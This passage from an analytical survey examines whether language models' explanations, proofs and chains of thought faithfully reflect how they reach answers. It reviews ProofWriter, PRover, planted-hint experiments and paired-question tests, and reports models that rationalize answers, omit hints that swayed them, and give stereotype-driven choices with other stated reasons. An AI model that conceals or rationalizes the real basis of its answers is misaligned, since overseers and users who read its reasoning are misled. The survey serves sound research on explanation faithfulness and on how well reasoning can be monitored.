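On the synthetic test, text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% without explanations, 81.1% when it answered first and 86.9% when it explained first. The improvement from 72.0% to 81.1% must come from the explanations in the worked examples, which the model read before answering, because it wrote its own explanations after its answers. Comparing explain-then-predict with a prompt that contains no explanations therefore overstates how much the model's own explanation contributes. The difference between the two orders, 5.8 points here, is a better measure.

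Ye and Durrett also checked whether each explanation was true to the facts supplied and whether the answer followed from it. The table shows their results on the synthetic test for one set of worked examples.

| Model | Written first | Answer correct | Explanation true to the facts | Answer follows from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Explanation | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| OPT | Answer | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
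| GPT-3 | Explanation | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3 | Answer | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | Explanation | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT | Answer | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Explanation | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When the answer came first, all four models wrote explanations that were more often consistent with the answer but less often factually correct. This pattern would be expected from rationalization. A model that has already written a wrong answer can either contradict it or misstate a fact to support it, and these models tended to misstate facts. A tree's consistency with the answer is therefore not evidence that the tree was written first.

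The explanation-first rows also show that earlier text doesn't always determine the answer. More than a third of InstructGPT's answers didn't follow from its explanation, so it had either processed the explanation incorrectly or used something else. But on HotpotQA, InstructGPT's answers followed from its explanations more often when it explained first (91.2%) than when it answered first (82.0%).

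### Newer models and the "Verbosity Tradeoffs" study

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models released up to early 2025, both with the answer written first and with the explanation written first. They measured what they call explanatory faithfulness, which matches the definition used here. They did not measure causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning.

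In one test, researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and asked the model again. If the new word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In one case, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the text implied that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave 99.8% probability to "neutral". With "greyish" inserted before "building", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", and its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

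A model could pass by repeating the whole question in every explanation, so Siegel and colleagues compare how often explanations mention inserted words that changed the answer with how often they mention inserted words that didn't. They prompted each instruction-trained model for explanations of different lengths, plotted the two rates for each length, and computed the area under the resulting curve. This measure, F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 to 1. A model scores 0.5 if its mentions carry no information about which words mattered, as when it copies out the question.

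Within each model family, larger models scored higher. Siegel and colleagues caution that these were ordinary commonsense tasks, on which the explanation that people find plausible may also be the true one. The trend may not hold on tasks where a model would conceal the real reason for its answer.

These headline scores average over both orders, so they don't show that either order is more faithful. The study does report that when models explained first, they tended to be more confident in their answers, and fewer insertions had an intermediate effect on the answer probabilities. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to the model conditioning its answer on the explanation. That is a causal effect, but it could be shallow. If the explanation already contains "so more runways would help most", almost any model will give a high probability to "more runways", whether the argument led it to that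 option or it had chosen it from the start.

### Deciding before the first word

Kumar and Talukdar, like Wiegreffe and colleagues, regard explaining before choosing an answer as somewhat unnatural, since the writer needs to know what to explain. A model still weighing all four measures for the airport would have little reason to begin with a premise about runways. Beginning there doesn't prove that the model had decided, because it might have been exploring one option, and we can't tell which from the order of the text.

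A small result in *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) suggests that the order of an output's parts may matter less than one would expect. Models selected passages as evidence and wrote an explanation, in both orders. The two sets of passages overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard index of 0.87 (the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either). In the paper's interpretation, the prompt shapes the whole output from the start. The experiment changed the position of the evidence, not the answer, so it is only suggestive about the order of answer and explanation.

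Later experiments have found that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing any reasoning, and an explain-then-predict format can't prevent this. The format can also mislead readers about which was written first. A backward proof, like those Gontier and colleagues trained models to write, begins with the statement to be proved and works down to the premises. If that statement contains the answer, the model has written the answer in the first line, even when the field labeled "answer" comes last.

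## Checking whether the answer and the proof agree

A model that writes its proof first may still have reached its answer some other way, and its mistakes can help show whether it did. If a model takes its answers from its proofs, bad proofs should lead to bad answers, so answers that stay right when the proofs are wrong probably come from somewhere else.

Researchers can only run this test if they know which proofs are right. Most of the evidence therefore comes from invented worlds like those of RuleTaker, where a program can check every proof. Tafjord and colleagues give this example in the ProofWriter paper:

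- Facts: Charlie is blue. Charlie is big.
- Rules: If someone is blue then they are kind. Kind people are young. If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
- Statement to judge: Charlie is quiet.

The statement is true. Charlie is blue, so Charlie is kind; Charlie is kind, so Charlie is young; and Charlie is big and young, so Charlie is quiet. The proof chains three rules, so it has a depth of 3. If a model answers "True" but its proof skips the first rule and goes straight from "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is young", the answer is correct but the proof is wrong.

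Ideally, an experimenter would check, for each question, whether the stated proof implies the stated answer. Most studies instead compare how often the answers are right with how often the proofs are. This is a rough substitute, because a proof that misstates a fact can still imply the stated answer, and a wrong answer can follow from a wrong proof. But a large gap between the two rates does mean that many right answers come with proofs that fail to establish them.

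### PRover

PRover, introduced in *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), was the first system to produce proofs as well as answers for RuleTaker's worlds. It is built on a language model called RoBERTa, which converts the facts, the rules and the question into lists of numbers. Three small modules then take those numbers as input.

- The answer module outputs "True" or "False" from a numerical summary of the whole input.
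- The node module decides, for each fact and rule, whether it belongs in the proof.
- The edge module decides, for each pair of facts or rules, whether one feeds into the other.

An optimization program then picks the most probable set of connections that forms a legal, connected proof. The result shows which facts and rules the proof uses and how they connect, but unlike a full entailment tree, it has no intermediate conclusions such as "Charlie is young".

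PRover's answer, node and edge modules share RoBERTa and train together on the sum of their errors. But the answer module never receives the output of the node and edge modules, and they never receive its answer, so neither the proof nor the answer can produce the other. PRover is a clear case of the third causal picture, in which the question produces both separately, so it shows what result the test gives when we already know which picture is correct.

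| Depth of proof | Answers right | Proofs right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 65.1% |

On depth-0 questions, which only require looking up a fact, answers and proofs are almost always both right. The design separates answers from proofs at every depth, but this shows only when the proofs are hard enough to go wrong. An overseer who saw only the depth-0 results might therefore conclude that the answers came from the proofs.

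Saha and colleagues also removed parts of PRover to see what each contributed. Without the constraints on the proof's structure, proof accuracy across all depths fell from 87.1% to 81.9%, while answer accuracy went from 99.3% to 99.4%. Answer accuracy was also 99.4% without the edge module, which PRover needs to produce a complete proof. RuleTaker's original model, which has neither a node nor an edge module, answered 99.2% of questions correctly.

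Learning to produce proofs did affect the answers under harder conditions. When both systems were trained only on depth-0 questions and tested on questions up to depth 5, PRover's answers were about 15 percentage points more accurate than RuleTaker's. On small hand-written worlds about birds and electrical circuits, PRover got 86.5% right and RuleTaker 80.1%. Saha and colleagues suggest that training on proofs biases the model toward "proof-based predictions". The shared part of the network may well have learned something useful about how facts and rules combine. The answer module uses whatever that part learned, but it does not take the proof that the user sees as input.

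Saha and colleagues conclude that PRover's answers and proofs are consistent because a right proof almost always comes with a right answer. At depth 5, the proof is right on 65.1% of the questions, and the proof and the answer are both right on 65.1%. But 99.3% of the answers are right, so almost any proof would come with a right answer. Even if right answers and right proofs were independent, both would be right on 0.993 × 65.1% = 64.6% of the questions.

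The informative cases are the 34.9% of depth-5 questions with wrong proofs. The model answered 99.3% − 65.1% = 34.2% of all depth-5 questions correctly despite a wrong proof, which is about 98% of the questions with wrong proofs.

PRover's answer errors are slightly connected to its proof errors. It got only about 14 of the 2,003 depth-5 answers wrong, and nearly all of those came with wrong proofs, compared with about five if the two kinds of error were independent. This doesn't require the answer to depend on the proof, since all three modules are more likely to make errors on a question that their shared network represents badly.

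### ProofWriter and its step-by-step check

When both models had trained on depth-5 questions, All-At-Once, the version of ProofWriter that gives its answer first, got 86.4% of proofs right at that depth, far more than PRover. Both models got 99.3% of answers right. When All-At-Once had to write longer proofs than it had trained on, a large gap opened between its answer accuracy and its proof accuracy.

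The model trained only to depth 3 got 99.3% of the answers right at depth 4, but only 71.4% of the proofs. At depth 5, the scores fell to 93.7% and 35.1%, so the model gave the right answer with a wrong proof on at least 58.6% of those questions. These scores are for the open-world setting, where "Unknown" is a possible answer.

A smaller version of the model, with 770 million parameters instead of 11 billion, got more answers right but fewer proofs. At depth 5, it got 98.9% of the answers right but only 24.4% of the proofs. If the answers depended on the ability that produces the proofs, the smaller model should have done worse on both.

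Unfamiliar wording didn't have the same effect. On the worlds about birds and circuits, the All-At-Once model trained to depth 5 got 85.5% of the answers and 84.5% of the proofs right. Both scores were lower than usual, but they were only one point apart. The proofs there were no deeper than those in training, so the large gap elsewhere seems to have more to do with proof length than with unfamiliar material in general.

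Unlike PRover, ProofWriter writes out its intermediate conclusions, so Tafjord and colleagues were able to ask the model about each step separately.

1. Give the model only "Charlie is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are kind", and ask whether Charlie is kind.
2. Give it only "Charlie is kind" and "Kind people are young", and ask whether Charlie is young.
3. Give it only "Charlie is big", "Charlie is young" and the last rule, and ask whether Charlie is quiet.

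The proof passes if the model answers "True" each time. The questions are easy, because each needs one rule and includes nothing irrelevant.

The model trained to depth 5 got 91.4% of the proofs at that depth right, and 90.8% were both right and passed the check. The model trained only to depth 3 got 35.1% of the depth-5 proofs right, but 16.4% were both right and passed the check, so more than half of its correct proofs failed it.

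When the model fails to confirm a proof that was scored as correct, the reason may be a wrong intermediate conclusion rather than a rejection of sound steps. The proof score that Tafjord and colleagues adopted from PRover depends only on which facts and rules a proof cites and how they connect, not on its intermediate conclusions. If the model cites everything correctly for Charlie but writes "Charlie is round" instead of "Charlie is young", the proof still counts as correct. But in the second question of the check, the model has to say whether Charlie is round, given that he is kind and that kind people are young, and it should not confirm that. Tafjord and colleagues say the check mostly measures whether the model wrote the correct intermediate conclusions, because it is almost perfect on one-step questions. They also warn that an unconfirmed proof isn't necessarily wrong.

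On this interpretation, 16.4% is the better estimate of how often the long proofs were correct, because readers follow the sentences in a proof. A proof that cites the right rules but draws the wrong conclusions from them doesn't explain a right answer.

### Models that did better without proofs

In both systems so far, the text of the proof could not influence the answer. Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, trained models that wrote the proof before the answer. The models had to work out family relationships from stories. In one story, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister, and Gregorio is Natasha's brother. The question is how Florence is related to Betty, and the correct answer is that she is Betty's granddaughter.

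The researchers trained small models on 300,000 stories with two, four or six facts, and tested them on stories with two to ten. Some models learned forward proofs, which start from the facts. For example, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter and Gregorio is Natasha's brother, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Florence is Gregorio's sister, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. Other models learned backward proofs, which give the same steps in reverse order. Each kind of proof had a short form and a long form that derived extra facts. Another group of models wrote "none" instead of a proof and then gave the answer.

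A program counted a proof as valid only if every step followed the rules of kinship and used facts from the story or an earlier step.

- The models that wrote no proof tended to answer more accurately than all the models that wrote one.
- Backward proofs led to better answers than forward proofs, but they were less often valid.
- When the researchers supplied the correct proof, every proof-trained model beat the no-proof models on stories of up to six facts.

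The second result looks paradoxical, but Gontier and colleagues offer an explanation. A model is more likely to get the first step of a proof right than the last, and the first step of a backward proof contains the answer. Even if the model gets every later step wrong, it can copy the answer from the first, so the answer still comes from the text of the proof, though only from that step.

Because the no-proof models succeeded, Gontier and colleagues warned that models which write proofs may do so "in a decoupled way" from the computations that produce the answer, which could give users "a false sense of explainability". Their experiments don't establish this. The no-proof models show that the task doesn't require a written proof, but a model trained with proofs may still rely on them.

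The third result suggests that these models relied on their proofs to some extent, since replacing a model's own proof with a correct one improved its answers. But a correct proof contains the answer, so the improvement could again come from copying. Copying also had limits, since on stories longer than those in training, the models often failed to give the right answer even when given the correct proof.

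### Other reasons for a wrong proof beside a right answer

A large gap doesn't by itself show rationalization, since PRover has a gap of 34 points at depth 5 and can't rationalize. A gap can count against the claim that the proof produced the answer, but it can't distinguish a proof built from the answer from one that merely shares a source with it. Even as evidence that the proof didn't produce the answer, a gap has several possible weaknesses.

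Proofs from PRover and ProofWriter are scored strictly, with no partial credit. In a quarter of the cases where PRover chose the wrong facts and rules at depth 5, it had included everything it needed but added something unnecessary, which may not make the argument invalid. But strict scoring is fairer here than for EntailmentBank, because these data sets list every valid proof of each statement (more than 3,000 for some questions) and a proof only has to match one of them.

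Saha and colleagues report that PRover finds, on average, six of the seven connections in a depth-5 proof. If that average covers all the depth-5 proofs, it includes the 65.1% that have every connection. The wrong proofs would then be missing nearly three connections each on average, and most of them would have more than a small error.

Two other studies point in different directions. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) compared answers and proofs across 48 experiments. The share of right answers correlated poorly with the strictest measure of proof accuracy and best with the most permissive one. The paper concludes that strict scoring may underestimate a model's reasoning and that right answers are a reasonable guide to it. But a correlation across experiments can't show that the answer to any particular question came from its proof. *BoardgameQA* (2023) tested models on reasoning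 with contradictory information and checked 50 proofs per model by hand instead of relying on exact matching. The models mostly selected the right rules, but they often wrote wrong proofs for answers they got right.

A depth-5 proof requires many correct choices while the answer requires only one, so proofs would be wrong more often even if the model reasoned well. ProofWriter may have worked out internally that a statement was true, then failed to write the proof because it was longer than any it had seen. Gontier and colleagues' models had trouble copying from long proofs, which makes this more believable. If so, the model did reason its way to the answer, but the written proof is still a poor record of that reasoning.

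**Guessing.** A model that relies on a wrong proof can still be right by luck, especially when there are only two answers. We can work out how much luck the results would require. Let *a* be the share of right answers, *p* the share of right proofs, and *g* the share of right answers among the questions with wrong proofs. If every right proof comes with a right answer, then

a = p + (1 − p)g, and so g = (a − p) / (1 − p).

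A model that took its answers from its proofs, and in effect guessed at random whenever the proof was wrong, would have a *g* of about 50%. The table applies this to the depth-5 results. The ProofWriter models had been trained only up to depth 3.

| Model | Answers right | Proofs right | g | Answers right if g were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | 99.3% | 65.1% | 98% | 82.6% |
| ProofWriter, small, open world | 98.9% | 24.4% | at least 98% | 62.2% |
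| ProofWriter, large, open world | 93.7% | 35.1% | at least 90% | 67.6% |
| ProofWriter, large, closed world | 72.9% | 27.4% | at least 63% | 63.7% |

Coin tossing can't explain the first three rows, but it could explain much of the last, which uses RuleTaker's original convention that a statement without a proof is false. Results from the same 11-billion-parameter design are therefore strong evidence against the claim that the answer depends on the proof under one convention, but weak evidence under the other, although the gap is large in both.

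A model can also score well above chance by using shortcuts. In invented worlds, a statement is more likely to have a proof when there are more rules, so a model can do well by responding to the number of rules. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a classifier that gave answers without proofs. It got 98.6% right on problems from the same generating procedure as its training data, and between 72% and 75% on problems from two other procedures. Near-perfect answers, like PRover's, therefore aren't sufficient evidence of hidden reasoning.

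Writing the proof first didn't remove the shortcuts. Enström and colleagues trained another model to write a whole proof that ended in "TRUE" or "FALSE", and it learned that deep problems are usually false. On the deepest problems generated by one unfamiliar procedure, it recognized only 3% of the true statements. It still answered 76.5% of the problems correctly because about three quarters of the statements were false.

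**Errors in genuine reasoning.** Enström and colleagues also built a system that generates its proofs one step at a time, while a conventional program applies each chosen rule and tracks what is known so far. More than 99% of the proofs were fully consistent, and the researchers sorted the remaining errors into four types.

| Error | What happened | Highest rate in any test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existing rule | The model cited a rule that wasn't in the problem, for example by writing "courageous" for "fearless" or dropping a condition | 0.87% |
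| Inapplicable rule | The model cited a real rule whose conditions weren't met | 0.02% |
| Unexhausted search | The model concluded "False" while some rules still applied | 0.02% |
| Spurious match | The model concluded "True" after proving a different statement, such as "adorable" when the question was about "cute" | 0.007% |

Answers were right slightly more often than proofs were consistent, because most of the faulty rules were close to real ones and the system usually still reached the correct answer. In these cases the proof is wrong even though the system reached the right answer by working through the steps. These mismatches are rare and come from copying errors. Readers can tell them from proofs whose reasoning went wrong by looking at the individual proofs, but not from the totals alone.

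### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

More capable models also write steps that they reject when asked about them separately, though the evidence comes from formal logic rather than trees of sentences. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gave models 300 problems, each with premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Every step in a proof had to state a formula and name at most five earlier formulas that it followed from, and a program checked each step. Gemini 3.1, the best model in the comparison, proved 72% of the conclusions, and GPT-5.2 proved 53%.

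Many of the failures contained elementary errors. At one point GPT-5.2 established "A16 or A15" and then inferred A15 from it. Gemini 3.1 inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It may have confused that premise with the neighboring one, "if not A4 then not A10", which would have made the inference valid, but other errors had no similar explanation.

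Arkoudas and Batzoglou then took one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error and asked the model that had written the proof whether the conclusion followed. The nine leading models they tested rejected all 928 steps and gave counterexamples. They also rated the questions as easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard). A general tendency to say no can't explain this result, because a valid step has no counterexample.

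To measure the conflict, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define an "epistemic stability index". If *f* is the fraction of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects, the index is

1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6.

GPT-5.2's proofs conflicted with its own judgments in 58 of 300 cases (19%), and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least stable model, did so in 161 of 300 (54%). GPT-5.2 had the best index of the nine models, 0.62, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret as a chance of nearly 40% that one of its proofs conflicts with its own judgments. That overstates the problem, because the logarithm in the index deliberately increases the penalty for small values of *f*, so the index is no longer a probability.

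These results weaken step-by-step checks as evidence about where an answer came from. When ProofWriter confirms a step, that is reassuring only if the model's judgment of an isolated step resembles what it does while writing a proof, and in these 928 cases it did not. A model can reject a step it relied on a moment earlier, just as people can spot a mistake in their own work when they see it out of context.

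Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the errors to the burden of managing a long proof, which keeps the model from applying what it can do in a simple question. The models may instead have been trying to reach a conclusion they already knew. As in EntailmentBank, each problem supplied the statement to prove, so a model that got stuck could assert whatever it needed next. If so, most errors should bring the proof closer to the conclusion, whereas careless errors should lead away from it about as often as toward it. The published comparison counts the faulty steps but doesn't sort them by whether they lead toward the conclusion.

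## Changing the facts or the question and watching the answer

Comparing answers with proofs relies on the mistakes a model happens to make. An experimenter can also edit the facts or the question and have the model write a new explanation and answer. If the edit changes the answer, a faithful explanation should reflect the edit.

### Taking away the premises

If an answer comes from a tree, and the tree comes from the supplied facts, the model should not be able to answer without those facts. Creswell and Shanahan tested three systems this way. Proof + Answer writes a whole proof and then an answer, and EntailmentWriter + Answer does the same with a tree. Selection-Inference, their own design, builds its proof one step at a time and must take its answer from the last conclusion.

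The first experiment replaced the facts for each EntailmentBank question with facts from another question, so the airport question might come with facts about melting ice. The second gave the systems the rules needed for a ProofWriter problem but none of the facts. For the statement "Charlie is quiet", a system would read the three rules but would not be told that Charlie is blue or big.

| Test | System | Right with the proper context | Right with the altered context |
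|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, unrelated facts | Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 30.0% |
| | EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| | Selection-Inference | 72.4% | 9.4% |
| ProofWriter, rules only | Proof + Answer | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| | EntailmentWriter + Answer | 53.5% | 53.4% |
| | Selection-Inference | 78.3% | 29.5% |

Creswell and Shanahan conclude that the first two systems often "cheat" and that, on ProofWriter, only Selection-Inference reliably uses its reasoning to answer. But the scores look different when compared with guessing.

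With four options per question, guessing gets about 25% of the EntailmentBank questions right. EntailmentWriter's 23.0% is no better than chance. Proof + Answer's 30.0% is slightly better, but on a test of, say, 300 questions, guessing would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so the excess is weak evidence that the system was answering without the right facts. Both systems lost at least 27 points without those facts, so their answers depended heavily on them. They may still have answered from the facts without using the tree. This experiment can't rule that out, because unrelated facts would lower accuracy whether or not the systems used the tree.

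Selection-Inference scored far below chance because it is the only system that can answer "Unknown", which counts as wrong. A system that answered "Unknown" to 62% of the questions and guessed on the rest would also score about 9.4%.

On ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan used only statements that can be proved true or false, so guessing gets 50% right. EntailmentWriter scored barely above that even with all the facts. One of its unsupported final conclusions, that the dog does not chase the dog, came from "If something is nice then it chases the cow" and "The dog chases the cow". EntailmentWriter had so little accuracy to lose that losing almost none doesn't show it used a shortcut.

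Proof + Answer was 15.4 points above chance with the facts and 11.2 points above without them. No valid proof exists without the facts, so nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing must be available without a valid proof. Creswell and Shanahan suggest the model looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question. For example, the last rule about Charlie ends in "quiet", which makes "True" a good guess.

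The contrast with Selection-Inference mostly doesn't hold up. Selection-Inference answered "Unknown" in 69.7% of the rules-only cases and gave an answer in the other 30.3%. Since it got 29.5% of all cases right, about 97% of those answers were correct, even though the context contained no facts to support them. It presumably drew a rule's conclusion without establishing the rule's conditions, which would usually give the right answer because the context contained only the rules from the correct proof. If it had tossed a coin instead of answering "Unknown", it would have scored about 64%, slightly more than Proof + Answer. Abstaining is useful when the facts are missing, but a fair comparison would allow it for all three systems or for none.

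### Planting a reason

Experimenters can also plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. The tree about late passengers would fail this test because it omits the user's remark. The remaining evidence comes from chains of thought and other free-form explanations, not from entailment trees.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested models on difficult reasoning tasks with biased prompts. Some prompts contained worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In another task, models had to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation, with weak evidence that could make either one a slightly more plausible choice. Models could use this evidence to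 justify a choice that reflected a social stereotype.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this method to models that write long reasoning before they respond. It used six kinds of hints on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

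Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and counted as influential if the model chose that option with the hint but gave a different answer without it. The five hints that added text to the question influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning chains for 69.7% of them.

| Content of the hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
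|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size didn't predict them well.

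These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define acknowledgment. For the figures above, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method first searched for telltale words and accepted any match, which raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A chain can mention the professor without stating that the professor's hint decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate also varies between studies. It was 74.8% in Young's study, almost double the rate in the earlier one, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model.

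Which text the overseer reads also matters. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final responses might also omit the hint because they are short. Either way, an overseer who sees only a tree in the final response will miss influences that the reasoning trace reveals.

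A model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for it to report. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model first answers correctly, hinting at wrong answers, and asking open-ended questions so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) subtracts a baseline, the rate at which models give the hinted answer without the hint. After this correction, all eleven models it tested still followed simple hints without saying so, though the size of the effect varied about tenfold. Models rarely did this when the hint took some work to use. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above the baseline.

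*Unspoken Hints* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, which acknowledged hints given as equations far more often than hints that simply stated the answer. This is a problem for short entailment trees about school science, because a model that can use a hint without any written work can fill the whole tree with other reasons.

### Whether an unmentioned hint proves rationalization

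*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete but still describe part of the reasoning accurately, because an explanation has to leave things out. This corresponds to Jia and colleagues' distinction between completeness and necessity.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the estimate reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. More samples made little difference for these three models when the answer was planted in tags or marked with black squares. The Gemma result shows that the model can mention the professor. But an overseer usually reads only one explanation, which may leave out the hint even if other samples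 would have mentioned it.

They also measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain. Let *x* be the question and *c* the chain written for it, let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with the hint, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

To measure the direct effect, Zaman and Srivastava add the hint to the question but keep the old chain. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the old question but substitute the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three data sets, even though these chains didn't mention the hint. They conclude that the chains weren't purely post-hoc.

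I think this conclusion is too strong. As with the more confident answers that Siegel and colleagues found, a chain may raise an option's probability just by naming it, even if the model had chosen that option before writing the chain. The experiment does refute the idea that a chain never affects the answer when it doesn't mention the hint.

### Asking the question both ways around

Planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on pairs of ordinary questions that must have opposite answers. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 runs, noting in one of them that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. But when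 asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "No" in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 such pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions.

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
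- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, leaned toward "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The last two conditions make an isolated error less likely to be counted. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

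These figures look much better than those from the hint studies, but the denominators differ. The hint studies count omissions only among answers that a hint changed, while this study counts unfaithful pairs among all pairs. In Young's experiment, 3,115 influenced answers lacked an acknowledgment of the hint, about 10% of all runs with a text hint.

The very low rates are also hard to interpret because some questions remained ambiguous. Better filtering had already reduced the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of what remains is ambiguous. This ambiguity could explain the few pairs on which DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, but not GPT-4o-mini's rate.

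A contradiction shows that the two explanations don't express one stable line of reasoning, but not that the answer came first. The order of the names might lead a model to recall a different release date for the same film, and the model could then derive its answer from the wrong date. In that case the explanation would be false but might still have produced the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and sorted the unfaithful pairs to see how often it could apply. In the median model, 52% of the pairs changed the facts but kept the same argument. They consider these suspicious too, because the model gets the fact right for one question and wrong for the other in a way that suits its preferred answer. But faulty recall followed by sound reasoning would produce the same pattern. The 18% of pairs in which the model cited the same facts but changed its argument are better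 evidence, because differences in recall can't explain them.

### Changing one concept

The insertion test that Siegel and colleagues ran on 75 models goes back to *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* by Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023). They trained one network to find words that would change another network's answer when inserted into a question, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. In one example, the model had to judge the sentence "A tall person in a suit" against a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony. It answered "neutral", since not all men are tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", it answered "contradiction", which is right because the suit is black, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

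When an insertion of either kind changed the answer, the explanation left out the inserted words 49% to 58% of the time on e-SNLI and 82% to 88% of the time on CommonsenseQA. These ranges cover four designs, including explain-then-predict, which Camburu and colleagues had expected to be more faithful. No design was consistently better. On CommonsenseQA, explain-then-predict had detected omissions on 59% of all test questions, the highest share of the four, partly because insertions changed its answers most often.

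An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. An explanation that cites that other part could then be correct. Atanasova and colleagues think such cases are rare but leave the question to later work.

Their second test turns the model's explanation into a new question. A model answered that people talking outside a building were not necessarily "having a chat before going into the work building", with the explanation that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first entails the second. On e-SNLI, the answer changed in about 17% to 24% of the cases where the researchers could build such a question. Like ProofWriter's step-by-step check, this test can't rule out that the model used the reason when answering the original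 question.

Matton changes whole concepts rather than single words. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When Matton swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, GPT-3.5 still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time.

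Matton's method turns this into a measurement.

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing.
2. The tested model answers every version 50 times.
3. The causal effect of a concept is the average distance between the answer probabilities before and after the change, D(P(answer | changed question) ‖ P(answer | original question)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
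4. The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across concepts, from −1 to 1.

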